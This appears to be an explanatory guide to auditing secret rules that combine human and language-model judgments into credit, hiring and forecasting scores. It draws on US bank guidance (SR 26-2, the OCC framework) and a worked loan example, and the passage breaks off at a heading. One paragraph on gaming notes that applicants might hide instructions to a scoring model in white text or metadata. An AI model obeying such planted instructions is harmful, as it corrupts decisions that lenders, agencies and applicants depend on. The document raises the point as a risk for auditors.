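# Auditing undisclosed algorithms that combine human and AI judgments into decision signals

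## What a decision signal is and why its combining rule is kept secret

A decision signal is a score, probability, rating or ranking that someone uses to make a decision. Banks lend on credit scores, employers shortlist applicants on match scores, and investors buy shares partly on ratings of the companies that issue them. Many signals combine several opinions, from people, AI systems or both, into one number. The firm that sells the number often does not disclose how it combined them, so anyone who audits the signal, or judges whether an audit was good enough, is examining a procedure that its owner would prefer to keep private.

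A judge is any human or AI system whose assessment is one of the inputs to a decision signal. The combining rule, or aggregation algorithm, turns the judges' assessments into one signal. The simplest rule is the plain average. Francis Galton showed in 1907 that averaging a crowd's estimates gave a more accurate figure than the individual estimates did, and statisticians have been adding alternatives since. In *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues reviewed the field and found a wide array of rules with no consensus on the best. Some rules weight each judge by past accuracy. One well-known scheme gives a weight of zero to any judge whose record falls below a threshold, so a supplier could advertise ten judges when only six affect the signal. Because there is no standard practice, the buyer of an undisclosed signal cannot assume that the supplier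 uses any particular rule.

Three parties matter to an audit. The supplier makes the signal, the user decides with it, and the affected person is the one the decision is about. One organisation can fill two of these roles, as Amazon did when it built a tool to screen its own job applicants. The supplier's role can also be split between firms. FICO writes the model for the most widely used American credit score, while three national credit bureaus hold the records that go into it. According to FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, the company neither stores personal data nor determines whether a credit file is accurate. An auditor with full access to FICO's model would still have to go to the bureaus to check whether the inputs were right.

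### Four signals and what their suppliers publish

The FICO score is a three-digit number, generally between 300 and 850, that lenders use to estimate how likely someone is to repay. Its inputs are credit report entries, not judgments in the strict sense, but its combining rule has long been partly public. In *Consumer Understanding and Awareness of the Credit Granting Process*, St. John (2003) told the US Senate on FICO's behalf that the company had made all the factors in the score public in June 2000. FICO sorts these factors into five categories with approximate weights: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and credit mix. It also lists what the score leaves out, including income, race and home address.

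Fox Business' *10 fascinating things you probably didn't know about FICO credit scores* describes the formula itself as a closely guarded secret. The percentages are no substitute for it because they describe the population in general. *7 Commonly Missed FICO® Score Facts*, on the company's consumer site myFICO, explains that the exact breakdown depends on each person's credit profile. For example, a good mix of types of credit can help a new borrower much more than someone with a decade or two of history. The "35%" figure is therefore not enough to work out how many points one late payment will take off a person's score.

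Hiring software produces a similar number, with less public detail. Eightfold AI, a Californian company, sells employers a match score from 0 to 5 for how well an applicant fits a job. It describes in general terms what information the software uses, such as skills and work experience, but does not publish the model or weights an applicant would need to recompute the score.

In crowd forecasting, it is easy to see whose judgments are being combined. Hypermind sells firms probabilities for political, economic and scientific questions, derived from the predictions of hundreds of vetted forecasters. Clients can add forecasters of their own. The company says it rewards forecasters solely on performance, and it supplies a curated selection of their reasons with each forecast. It also says its algorithms came from research with UC Berkeley, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania on behalf of US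 intelligence agencies, but its description of the service does not include the rule for combining predictions. A client cannot tell from that description whether forecasters with better records get more weight, or how the rule treats a prediction that its author has not updated for a month.

For composite company ratings, the combining rule can be public while much of the input data is not. MSCI, a financial data and index company, grades companies from AAA to CCC on how well they manage environmental, social and governance risks. Under its published methodology, MSCI scores each company on issues it considers important for the industry, takes a weighted average and adjusts the result against industry peers. Much of the company-level data behind those scores goes only to paying clients, so an outsider who can describe how the rating works may still be unable to reproduce one.

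### Secret rules and unreadable rules

People call a system a "black box" when its owner chooses to keep the rule secret, but also when even an expert who can see the whole rule cannot say why it produced a given result. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) call the first condition deliberate opacity and the second technical inscrutability. They think people often overstate the technical problem, since a supplier can disclose a good deal about even the most opaque model, such as the characteristics of its training data and its main design choices.

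*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) separates "glass-box" systems, whose rules come from data but remain open to inspection by experts, from "black-box" systems, whose learned logic is hard for them to inspect. The distinction determines what an auditor has to ask for. The paper's glass-box example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool is a logistic regression, so an auditor with access can read the coefficients and see which variables raise a score. For a black-box system, the auditor instead varies the inputs and observes the outputs.

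Rystrøm and colleagues use Amazon's scrapped résumé screener as an example of the harder case. Amazon trained it on ten years of résumés, and it came to penalise applications that alluded to women's colleges or women's sports. They explain that no single rule inside the model contained the bias, so no one could have found it by looking for such a rule. Large language models are also black boxes. The boundary is a matter of degree, since a regression with thousands of variables can also be too complex for a person to follow.

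A decision signal that draws on language models can be opaque for two reasons: the models are too complex for people to see how they reach their judgments, and the supplier may keep secret the rule that combines those judgments. That rule may be only one line of arithmetic. If so, outsiders can't see it because the supplier chose not to disclose it, not because AI is complex.

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, kept the rule behind its old score secret, although the rule was simple in form. The bureau holds data on about 68 million people by its own count. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a paper from vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations, puts this at nearly the whole adult population. According to *Umbruch in der Score-Welt?* (Blasek, 2025), SCHUFA would disclose that it used logistic regression, but not which items went into the calculation or how they were weighted.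 Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that multiplies each item by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Anyone who knew the items and weights could reproduce the score on a spreadsheet. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the score formula and the weights were trade secrets, and that protecting them took priority over the individual's interest in transparency.

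Although simple in form, the old system used more than 250 criteria to produce six scores for different industries. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that SCHUFA replaced its basic score in March 2026 with one that it publishes in full. The new score is the sum of points from twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. One criterion counts inquiries and transactions for current accounts and credit cards over the past twelve months. According to SCHUFA, someone with none gets the maximum of 117 points, and someone with three or more gets the minimum.

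Suppliers usually give two reasons for secrecy. The trade-secret argument is that competitors who saw the rule could copy it without paying for the work behind it. The gaming argument is that people who knew the rule could raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. SCHUFA made both arguments in a statement in bank und markt's *Wer die Scoreformel offenlegen will, leistet Vorschub für Missbrauch und Betrug* (2018; roughly, "Whoever wants to disclose the score formula abets abuse and fraud"). Eight years later, SCHUFA was inviting people to calculate their own scores. This change makes both arguments harder to accept without evidence, though it does not refute them, because the rule SCHUFA opened was a new and simpler one.

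### Validation, audit and disclosure

Validation means checking that a model performs as expected for its intended use, and finding its limits. Either the supplier or the user can do it. An audit is an examination by someone independent of the people who built the signal. The auditor may repeat the validation or test whether the supplier's validation was sound. Disclosure means giving people outside the supplier information about the signal, such as its rule, inputs or error rates. The supplier can disclose this information to a regulator or a buyer without making it public.

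SCHUFA's two scores show why it is a mistake to confuse these. Under the old system, outside review went on for years with almost no disclosure to the people scored. According to Blasek, independent experts reviewed the method and the supervisory authority could see it, but those people could not.

SCHUFA discloses how its new score is calculated, but complaints have continued. It promises that people can work out their scores "without any statistical expertise". Between March and May 2026, advice centres heard from people whose ratings had dropped with the changeover although their finances had not changed. One man reported more than €300,000 in available funds, no debts and a score of 695. vzbv selected these cases because they were striking and warns that they do not show how common such experiences are. They also do not prove that the score is wrong, since people with that man's record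 may default more often than he would expect. The published points cannot settle this because they show only how SCHUFA reached 695, not whether that score predicts anything.

Blasek had raised the same difficulty in 2025, when the new score was still in development. Someone who took out three accounts or cards within 28 days would get 82 points on the relevant criterion, and someone who spread the same three over three months would get none, because SCHUFA counts everything within 28 days as a single event. That rule explains the scores, but evidence is needed to explain why the slower applicant should be a much worse risk. If the only answer is that SCHUFA's statistics show it, the reader has moved, in Blasek's phrase, from one black box into the next.

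### The loan example

The following case is invented and small enough to work through by hand. It is the running example for each step of an audit.

A supplier sells a lender an estimate of the probability that a personal loan will default within 12 months. Four human underwriters and six language models each read the applicant's file and estimate this probability. The supplier combines the ten estimates by a rule it does not disclose and sends the lender the result, which is the decision signal. The lender declines any application with a signal of 0.18 or above.

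| Part of the example | Value |
|---|---|
| Each of the four underwriters | 0.05 |
| Each of the six language models | 0.30 |
| Signal that the supplier sends | 0.20 |
| Lender's threshold for declining | 0.18 |
| Decision on this applicant | Decline |

Real judges would not agree this closely within each group. The numbers are identical within each group here so that the arithmetic is easy to follow and the only disagreement is between the people and the models. The lender would have approved the loan comfortably using the underwriters' figure alone but declined it using the models' figure alone, so the applicant's result depends on how the supplier weighs the two groups.

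A plain average of the ten probabilities is exactly 0.20. That is consistent with the signal but does not prove that the supplier uses a plain average, because other rules can produce the same number from the same inputs. An equally simple rule, averaging each group first and then weighting the two groups equally, would have produced 0.175, and the lender would have approved the loan.

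## Deciding how much scrutiny a signal needs

Working out which rule the loan supplier uses could take an auditor weeks of requests and tests. A lender may rely on dozens of signals, and most don't need that much scrutiny. US bank supervisors have spent fifteen years refining advice on how a bank should divide its effort among its models, and the method works for other decision signals with some adjustment. The user lists its signals and states what each one is for. It then rates how much depends on each signal and how easily the signal could go wrong, and uses those ratings to decide how thoroughly to validate it.

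### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the Fed's reference number. The agencies expected banks to review each model at least once a year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017.

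On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance sets no fixed interval for reviews, and their timing depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes and what data the bank has. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change to national banks, the OCC also withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

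### Setting the depth of review

A firm needs a list of its signals before it can rate them, because it can't rate a signal it has forgotten it uses. SR 26-2 describes this kind of inventory as common industry practice. The inventory covers models in development as well as those in use, with enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together. For a signal that combines judges, a useful entry would name the supplier and version, the judges as far as the user knows them, the decisions that depend on the signal, and the person responsible for it. Simple signals belong on the list too, since a simple rule can affect a decision as much as a complicated one.

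The statement of purpose should be narrow enough to rule out other uses. "Credit risk" is too vague, but a reviewer who reads "Estimates the probability that a personal loan will default within 12 months, for deciding whether to approve it" can see that setting interest rates is a different use. Even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if someone misapplies it, and the agencies advise further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose.

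Materiality is how much depends on the model. Under SR 26-2, it has two parts, exposure and purpose. Exposure is the weight of the model's output in business decisions, which a bank can often measure, for instance by portfolio size. Suppose the lender in the loan example makes mostly personal loans and receives 20,000 applications a year, for $12,000 on average. The signal then affects $240 million of requested credit. Counting the applications near the threshold is also useful. In the example, switching from a plain average to equal weights for the two groups moved the signal by 0.025. If 1,500 applications a year fall within 0.025 of the threshold, a rule change that moves the signal by that much could reverse decisions on up to $18 million of loans.

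Rating a model's purpose takes judgment. The agencies generally treat models as riskier if they are used to manage a bank's financial risks or meet regulatory requirements. An estimate of default helps manage financial risk, so it also rates high for purpose.

Both ingredients measure what is at stake for the bank. In 2011 the agencies defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences, and in 2026 they changed this to "adverse financial consequences". A lender that wrongly turns down a good borrower loses the profit on one loan, unless a lawsuit follows, but the borrower may lose much more. A bank could follow SR 26-2 faithfully and still give the consequences for affected people little weight, so an auditor concerned with those people has to rate these consequences separately.

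Inherent risk is how easily the model could go wrong, regardless of what depends on it. It rises with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions it needs, poor inputs and gaps in the data. The loan signal has high inherent risk because it depends on language models and an undisclosed combining rule.

The ratings then determine how much scrutiny the signal gets. For an immaterial model, the agencies think it may be enough to identify it, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material. If the lender has a second signal that ranks existing customers for a marketing email, a yearly check that nobody has started using it for credit decisions might be enough. A material model warrants more comprehensive and rigorous oversight. SR 26-2 has no scoring formula and no fixed number of tiers, so each organisation has to set its own thresholds. Writing them down before rating anything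 helps, because a team that has already chosen a supplier has a reason to find the signal immaterial.

### What a full validation contains

SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts. The review of conceptual soundness covers the model's design, including its assumptions, data and qualitative judgments. For the loan signal, a validator would ask why the supplier chose these ten judges and what justifies each judge's weight. Outcomes analysis compares the outputs with what later happened, such as whether borrowers defaulted. The agencies recommend outcomes analysis in particular for checking the quality of expert judgment when a model's design relies heavily on that judgment, as almost any signal made from judges' opinions does.

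Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. Language models are another reason to monitor, because a supplier can replace one with a newer version without changing the signal's name or scale. A validation done in January may therefore no longer apply in June.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. The agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, in which case sound practice is to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. A lender that starts using a 12-month default signal in January 2027 will not have a full year of outcomes for the first month's loans until early 2028. Before launch, the validator can test the signal only on old applications with known outcomes, and has to rely more on reviewing its design. A lender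 that can't wait for good evidence could send every application near the threshold to a loan officer until the first results arrive.

The work also needs someone who can get the model changed. SR 26-2 calls this effective challenge: critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to bring about changes. A data scientist at the supplier may have the expertise but not the independence. A consultant hired by the lender may have both but still lack standing if the lender's sales director can ignore the report. If the supplier refuses to change its rule, the lender can still change how it uses the signal, so the reviewer needs the authority to limit or stop that use. The agencies add that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on the validators' place in the organisation chart. This helps small firms without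 a separate validation department, but their reviewers still need to be independent.

Reviewing signals one at a time can miss a weakness that several of them share. SR 26-2 therefore covers aggregate risk, which arises when models depend on each other or on the same data, assumptions or methods. Suppose the lender's fraud alert and debt-collection score both use one of the language models that assess loan applications. An update that made this model rate self-employed people less favorably would shift all three signals at once, but each might look only slightly worse in its own review. The inventory can reveal this overlap only if it records which language models each supplier uses.

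### Who and what the guidance leaves out

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. It doesn't cover non-bank lenders, employers or hospitals, but they can still use its method.

It also sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. An OCC regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, bars examiners from criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with any supervisory guidance, though they may cite guidance as an example of safe and sound conduct. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

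A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". This is the exclusion that matters most for new signals. Other machine-learning models remain in scope.

### One signal, several answers

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. When each part of the loan signal is assessed separately, only some parts meet the definition.

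| Part of the loan signal | Position under SR 26-2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four underwriters | Not models | They are people, and their estimates are inputs |
| Six language models | Outside | Generative AI |
| Combining rule with weights fitted to past defaults | Inside | It uses statistics to produce an estimate |
| Combining rule that takes a plain average | Probably outside | Simple arithmetic |

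A plain average has no fitted weights that could be wrong. A validator can check a regression's weights by refitting it on new data. That procedure doesn't suit a language model that its developer updates every few months and that may give different answers to the same question.

But a plain average assumes that all ten judges deserve equal weight. In the loan example, this gives the six language models 60% of the total weight and turns an approval into a decline. Using six models and four people was the most important choice in the signal, yet under SR 26-2 that choice may fall outside the definition of a model because the calculation that follows is simple. A supplier could also take its combining rule out of scope by replacing fitted weights with equal ones, even though the lender would still use the result for the same kinds of decisions.

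Because the supplier doesn't disclose the rule, the lender can't tell whether it counts as a model. The 2011 definition left less doubt because it expressly covered methods whose inputs were partly or wholly expert judgment, provided the output was quantitative. The 2026 definition has no such sentence and adds the word "complex". One could argue that the loan signal as a whole is a complex quantitative "system" and therefore a single model, but the agencies did not address mixed systems, so that reading is not safe to rely on.

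The split makes some sense for dividing up technical methods, but not for setting the depth of an audit. Because the lender acts on the 0.20 rather than on its parts, an auditor should rate the signal as a whole, then choose a suitable test for each part.

Some controls still apply to the excluded parts. The agencies wrote in the same footnote that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for tools that SR 26-2 does not cover. Stanley (2026) likewise argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks are still obliged to address these risks. Credit and discrimination laws apply whether or not a lender uses a language model. Kuehner-Hebert reported in *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (2026) that the US Treasury published two voluntary resources in February 2026, an AI risk management framework for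 financial services and a lexicon of AI terms, with four more planned. The bank agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

### The OCC's framework for its examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. It covers ordinary AI, which the OCC calls "super intelligence" because a recent executive order applied that term to the technologies that federal law had called artificial intelligence. The bulletin fills part of the gap, since the OCC describes its framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems and leaves other AI models to the April guidance. For a national bank, the language models in the loan signal would fall mainly under the November bulletin and a fitted combining rule under the April guidance.

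The central principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use of AI by those consequences, by the transfer of agency (roughly, how much authority to act passes from people to the system) and by the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. By the same reasoning, a plain average used to decline loans could deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that nobody acts on. This approach is a better starting point for the loan signal than the definition in SR 26-2.

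The framework has sixteen components, from data governance to internal audit, and an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors a bank could consider when classifying a use, including whether the decision is reversible, how it affects customers, how explainable the output is and which other systems depend on it. A purely financial measure of materiality tends to miss reversibility and effects on customers.

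The OCC considers that some established model risk principles may be instructive. A bank might adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its reviews to how fast the system changes, whether its answers vary, and how far it relies on third parties or continuously updated models. For the loan signal, the bank might repeat some tests whenever the supplier changes a language model, and run the same application several times to see whether the result changes. Morrison Foerster also note that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. A signal with good average accuracy could still fail badly on a small group of unusual applications.

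The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that some executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought retaining overall accountability was more important than this distinction. Their point applies to the loan signal, because a loan officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day without reading the files is in the loop but checks little.

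The OCC wrote its framework for examiners and does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Under the framework, examiners should fit their work to the materiality of each use and not treat AI as a separate category of risk. An auditor can borrow the framework's questions but can't report a bank for failing to answer them, because banks are not required to meet it.

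### State, British and Canadian supervision

State regulators had acted first. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of which are too small to be the main audience for SR 26-2. The playbook covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

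Britain and Canada define models more broadly. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023, effective May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The statement's definition of a model expressly includes expert judgment as an input. The authority also asks firms to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, even when those methods are not models. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, effective May 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, with no exception for generative AI. A bank in Toronto would therefore have much less reason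 than one in New York to separate the language models in the loan signal from the rule that combines them.

### The dispute over the 2026 changes

Supporters of the US changes argue that supervisors had been spending effort in the wrong places. The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of its work to reduce unnecessary burden and promote risk-based examination. The American Bankers Association welcomed it for making room for responsible innovation. In July, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued for a lighter touch on low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). In August the OCC and FDIC went further and finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). Comptroller Jonathan Gould called this a return to risk-based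 supervision in a statement included in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. The federal guidance had stopped short of rules, but Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools for making sure that AI systems operate safely.

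American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to large language models was slowing thoughtful deployment. But it objects that the agencies removed a framework that didn't fit without replacing it, so banks will have to guess what answers would satisfy examiners. The article also recalls that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found SR 11-7 to be legally a rule despite its label as guidance. On that view, calling SR 26-2 guidance doesn't settle how much pressure banks will feel to follow it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports a different criticism, about the wider limits on examiners. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to scrap policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism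 of banks. That warning was about oversight of risks from AI, not model validation in particular.

The OCC's November framework partly addresses the first complaint by giving examiners a common set of questions about generative AI, but it doesn't give banks a standard to meet. The underlying disagreement is about whether banks will validate these systems well without one. A bank that loses money on bad loans has a strong reason to check its default estimates, which supports the lighter approach. It has a much weaker reason to look for good applicants whom it wrongly declined, because those losses never appear in its accounts. Materiality to the bank is therefore a reasonable guide to how much scrutiny errors that lead to bad loans need, but a poor guide for wrongful declines.

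### Rating the loan signal

Combining the factors in SR 26-2 with those in the OCC's framework gives the following ratings for the lender with 20,000 applications a year.

| Factor | The loan signal | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decides who gets a personal loan | High |
| Exposure | $240 million of requested credit a year, in the lender's main business | High |
| Inherent risk | Undisclosed rule; six language models among the judges | High |
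| Consequences for the applicant | Refusal of credit, with no review unless the lender offers one | High |
| Transfer of agency | A signal of 0.18 or above leads to a decline | High |
| Human oversight | Nobody reviews a decline before it takes effect | High |

The four human underwriters contribute judgments to the signal but don't oversee its output, and none of them could stop the decline. This explains the last row, which may otherwise look odd. A supplier that advertises "human expertise" in its signal is describing the inputs, and the lender still has to decide who, if anyone, reviews the output.

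This signal belongs in the top tier. The lender should start all three parts of the validation before first use, using outcomes from past applications in place of those it doesn't have yet. It should also give an independent reviewer the authority to suspend the signal, and require new tests whenever the supplier changes a judge or the combining rule. If the supplier won't say when it makes such changes, the lender can resubmit the same set of old applications every month and check whether the signal differs.

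If the lender used the same 0.20 only to decide which files a loan officer reads first, and the officer made every decision from the file, the signal would have less effect on decisions and would justify a lower tier. The lender would need to check that officers were really deciding from the file, for example by recording how often they approve applications with a high signal. If they almost never do, the signal is determining the outcome and belongs back in the top tier.

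## Getting access to a rule the supplier keeps secret

The loan signal needs full validation, but the lender can validate only what the supplier lets it examine. Each level of access allows different checks.

| Access | Checks it permits | What remains impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Written description of the judges and the rule | Judging whether the design suits the purpose | Confirming that the software follows the description, or that the signal predicts anything |
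| Past signals with outcomes | Measuring accuracy and error rates | Explaining an error, or knowing how the rule would treat an unusual case |
| Ability to submit test cases | Seeing how the signal responds when one detail changes, and whether the same file gets the same signal twice | Telling whether a judge or the combining rule caused a change |
| Each judge's assessment beside the final signal | Estimating each judge's weight, finding judges with no effect, spotting changes to the rule | Seeing how a judge reached its assessment |
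| Code, weights and data | Recalculating signals, finding programming errors, checking whether the data suits the purpose | Knowing why the supplier preferred this rule to others |
| Record of versions tried and rejected | Checking the reasons for the choice, and whether the supplier kept testing until one version looked good | Finding versions that the supplier never recorded |

The record of rejected versions matters because equally accurate rules can treat the same person differently, and the supplier should be able to explain why it chose the one it did.

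The lender doesn't need the supplier's permission to collect past signals with outcomes, one of the items in the table, because it keeps the signals it has bought and learns which borrowers default.

Test cases work better on software than on people. The lender can send the six language models a hundred copies of one file that differ only in the applicant's job title. The four underwriters would soon notice the repetition, so the supplier has to agree to mix such files with genuine ones. Even then, the lender can't always tell which judges responded to the change. If the rule is a plain average of the ten judges and the signal rises by 0.04, one model may have raised its estimate by 0.40, or all ten judges may have raised theirs by 0.04.

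Judge-level records remove that ambiguity, and they can also reveal the rule. If the rule is a weighted average with ten fixed weights, an auditor needs only about ten sufficiently different applications to calculate all the weights, or somewhat more if the supplier rounds its signals. A supplier with a simple rule therefore has a reason to withhold these records.

### What SR 26-2 expects when a vendor withholds its method

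SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and the other two bank agencies, has a short section on the complete models, data and individual parameter values that banks buy from vendors. The agencies accept that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for its own model. They still consider it important to validate vendor products, which either the bank or an outside party can do.

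In their view, sound practice includes understanding whether the model is conceptually sound, how it was designed, what data was used to develop it and how well it performs, then applying the same outcomes analysis and monitoring as for any other model. The results can support an adjustment to the output. For example, if the loan signal has been 0.02 too low for car loans, the lender could add 0.02 to those signals. A bank that has a vendor model customised should also document and justify the changes.

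A bank can do the monitoring without the vendor's cooperation, but it can't understand a design that the vendor won't describe. The agencies don't specify how much understanding is enough, and they list no contract terms that would secure it. As a partial substitute, they say that where evaluating a model's theory is impractical, a validator may learn more by benchmarking the model, which means comparing its results with another model's. A bank that wants more than this has to negotiate for it, because SR 26-2 isn't enforceable and so the bank can't tell the vendor that the guidance requires it.

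### Contract terms to secure before purchase

The lender has the most bargaining power before it signs. Four terms would give it most of the access in the table.

- Audit rights. The lender may appoint an independent auditor, who can run the code as well as read it, question the supplier's staff, and report to the lender without the supplier's approval.
- Judge-level logs. For every application, the supplier records each judge's estimate, any missing estimates, and the versions of the language models and combining rule. It keeps these logs for well over 12 months, because the lender won't know until then whether the borrower has defaulted.
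- Notice of changes. The supplier tells the lender before it changes a judge, a weight, the rule or the instructions it gives a language model. It also passes on notice of updates by the companies that develop the models.
- Retention of old versions. The supplier keeps every version it has used, so that an auditor can recalculate a disputed signal. If a developer withdraws an old language model, nobody can rerun it, and the logs are the only record left.

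A small lender may not get all four. Logs and notice of changes are the two most worth insisting on, because an auditor who arrives after a dispute can do little if nobody kept the records.

### Testing the arguments for secrecy

The trade-secret argument is strongest for a simple rule that works well. A competitor could license the same six language models and hire four underwriters within weeks. Learning how much weight each judge deserves would take much longer, and the supplier may have worked it out from years of loan results. Anyone who sees the ten weights can use them without doing that work. Cofone and Strandburg, who are generally sceptical of secrecy, accept that it is most justified for high-quality commercial systems. Such systems often take substantial investment to build, and a rival who could copy one would have little reason to improve it.

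Disclosing a rule can create a serious risk of gaming. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers public agencies that use a language model to help score research proposals. Applicants who knew the scoring criteria and the model's tendencies could tailor their proposals to the model instead of improving the research. Some might hide instructions to the model in white text or in the file's metadata. Loan applicants who submit a written statement could use the same tricks, and rewriting a statement takes almost no effort.

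Cofone and Strandburg set out four conditions that must all hold before a disclosure seriously increases gaming. The signal has to be a loose enough proxy for what the decision-maker wants to know. The disclosure has to concern something people can change, and the change has to be easy enough to be worth making. The change also has to improve the score without making the person any more deserving. In one of their examples, a charity wants to hire people devoted to community service. Applicants can easily fake devotion if the charity looks for a single ten-hour stint of volunteering. But it can safely publish a rule that looks for ten hours a week over five years, because few people who lack that devotion would volunteer that much.

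For the loan signal, these conditions apply differently to the combining rule and the instructions to the models. An applicant can't change how much weight the supplier gives the third underwriter. Applicants who learned that the models carry 60% of the weight might write for software rather than people, but they wouldn't learn from it what to write, as they might from the instructions. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to hide the instructions from applicants, but only a weak reason to hide the combining rule. It is no reason to hide either from an auditor who keeps them confidential. Cofone and Strandburg concede that a secret rule is sometimes the best available, when a more accurate rule that people couldn't game would be too difficult or expensive to build.

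They also question how long trade secrecy should last. Competitors can normally catch up lawfully by working out the method from the product or inventing it independently. For decision systems, both are often close to impossible because the results are scattered among the people scored, and the user or supplier may hold the only useful data. Secrecy can then last longer than a supplier needs to recover its investment. Buyers may also be unable to judge a signal's quality even after using it, so the supplier with the better rule doesn't necessarily win their business.

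### When secrecy protects the decision-maker

Cofone and Strandburg's main argument is about motives. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another but has different interests and can conceal what it does. They treat lenders, employers and the firms that supply them as agents of the public, because the law restricts their decisions for the public's benefit. Such an agent may put too little work into accuracy, since outsiders can't see the effort. It may also concentrate on the errors that people notice and neglect the rest. If the agent cites trade secrets or the risk of gaming as a reason for secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting an investment or hiding a poor design.

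One of their examples is PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would happen. They cite false-positive figures of 99.4% to 99.9%, depending on the type of crime, and attribute them to the buyers' incentives, because police departments complain about crimes the system misses but not about places it wrongly flags. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Crime at any one place and time is rare, so even a carefully designed system would raise many false alarms.

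Their remedy starts with an error profile, which shows, for each group of people, how often a system wrongly grants a benefit and how often it wrongly refuses one. A system that is wrong about 10% of people overall could be wrong about 3% of one group and 35% of another that makes up about 22% of the total. Publishing these rates wouldn't help anyone copy the rule or cheat it. If the rates showed a marked imbalance, the decision-maker would have to justify it or disclose more. Some imbalances are justified. Criminal courts, for example, accept more wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions.

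In lending, nobody learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid, so the error rate for declined applicants is unknown. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating it from the developer's test data or from a more thorough review of a sample of cases. The test data has a weakness, since it comes from the party whose choices are in question. If no estimate exists, they regard that as a warning sign in itself and would compare decisions between groups, which doesn't require knowing outcomes. They would also require the supplier to disclose its method of calculation. An auditor should check that method.

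Disclosure can also differ by audience. The public could see error rates, results by group and the sources of the data. Auditors or an expert agency could see the code and the model, and would ask for more detail if the first disclosures raised doubts. A general description reveals the least, but it is of limited use in an audit. For example, a hiring firm can truthfully list "fairness" as a design principle while training its model on data that favours one group. These are proposals for lawmakers and courts, so a lender has no legal right to an error profile yet, but it can ask for one in the contract.

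### Access through the courts

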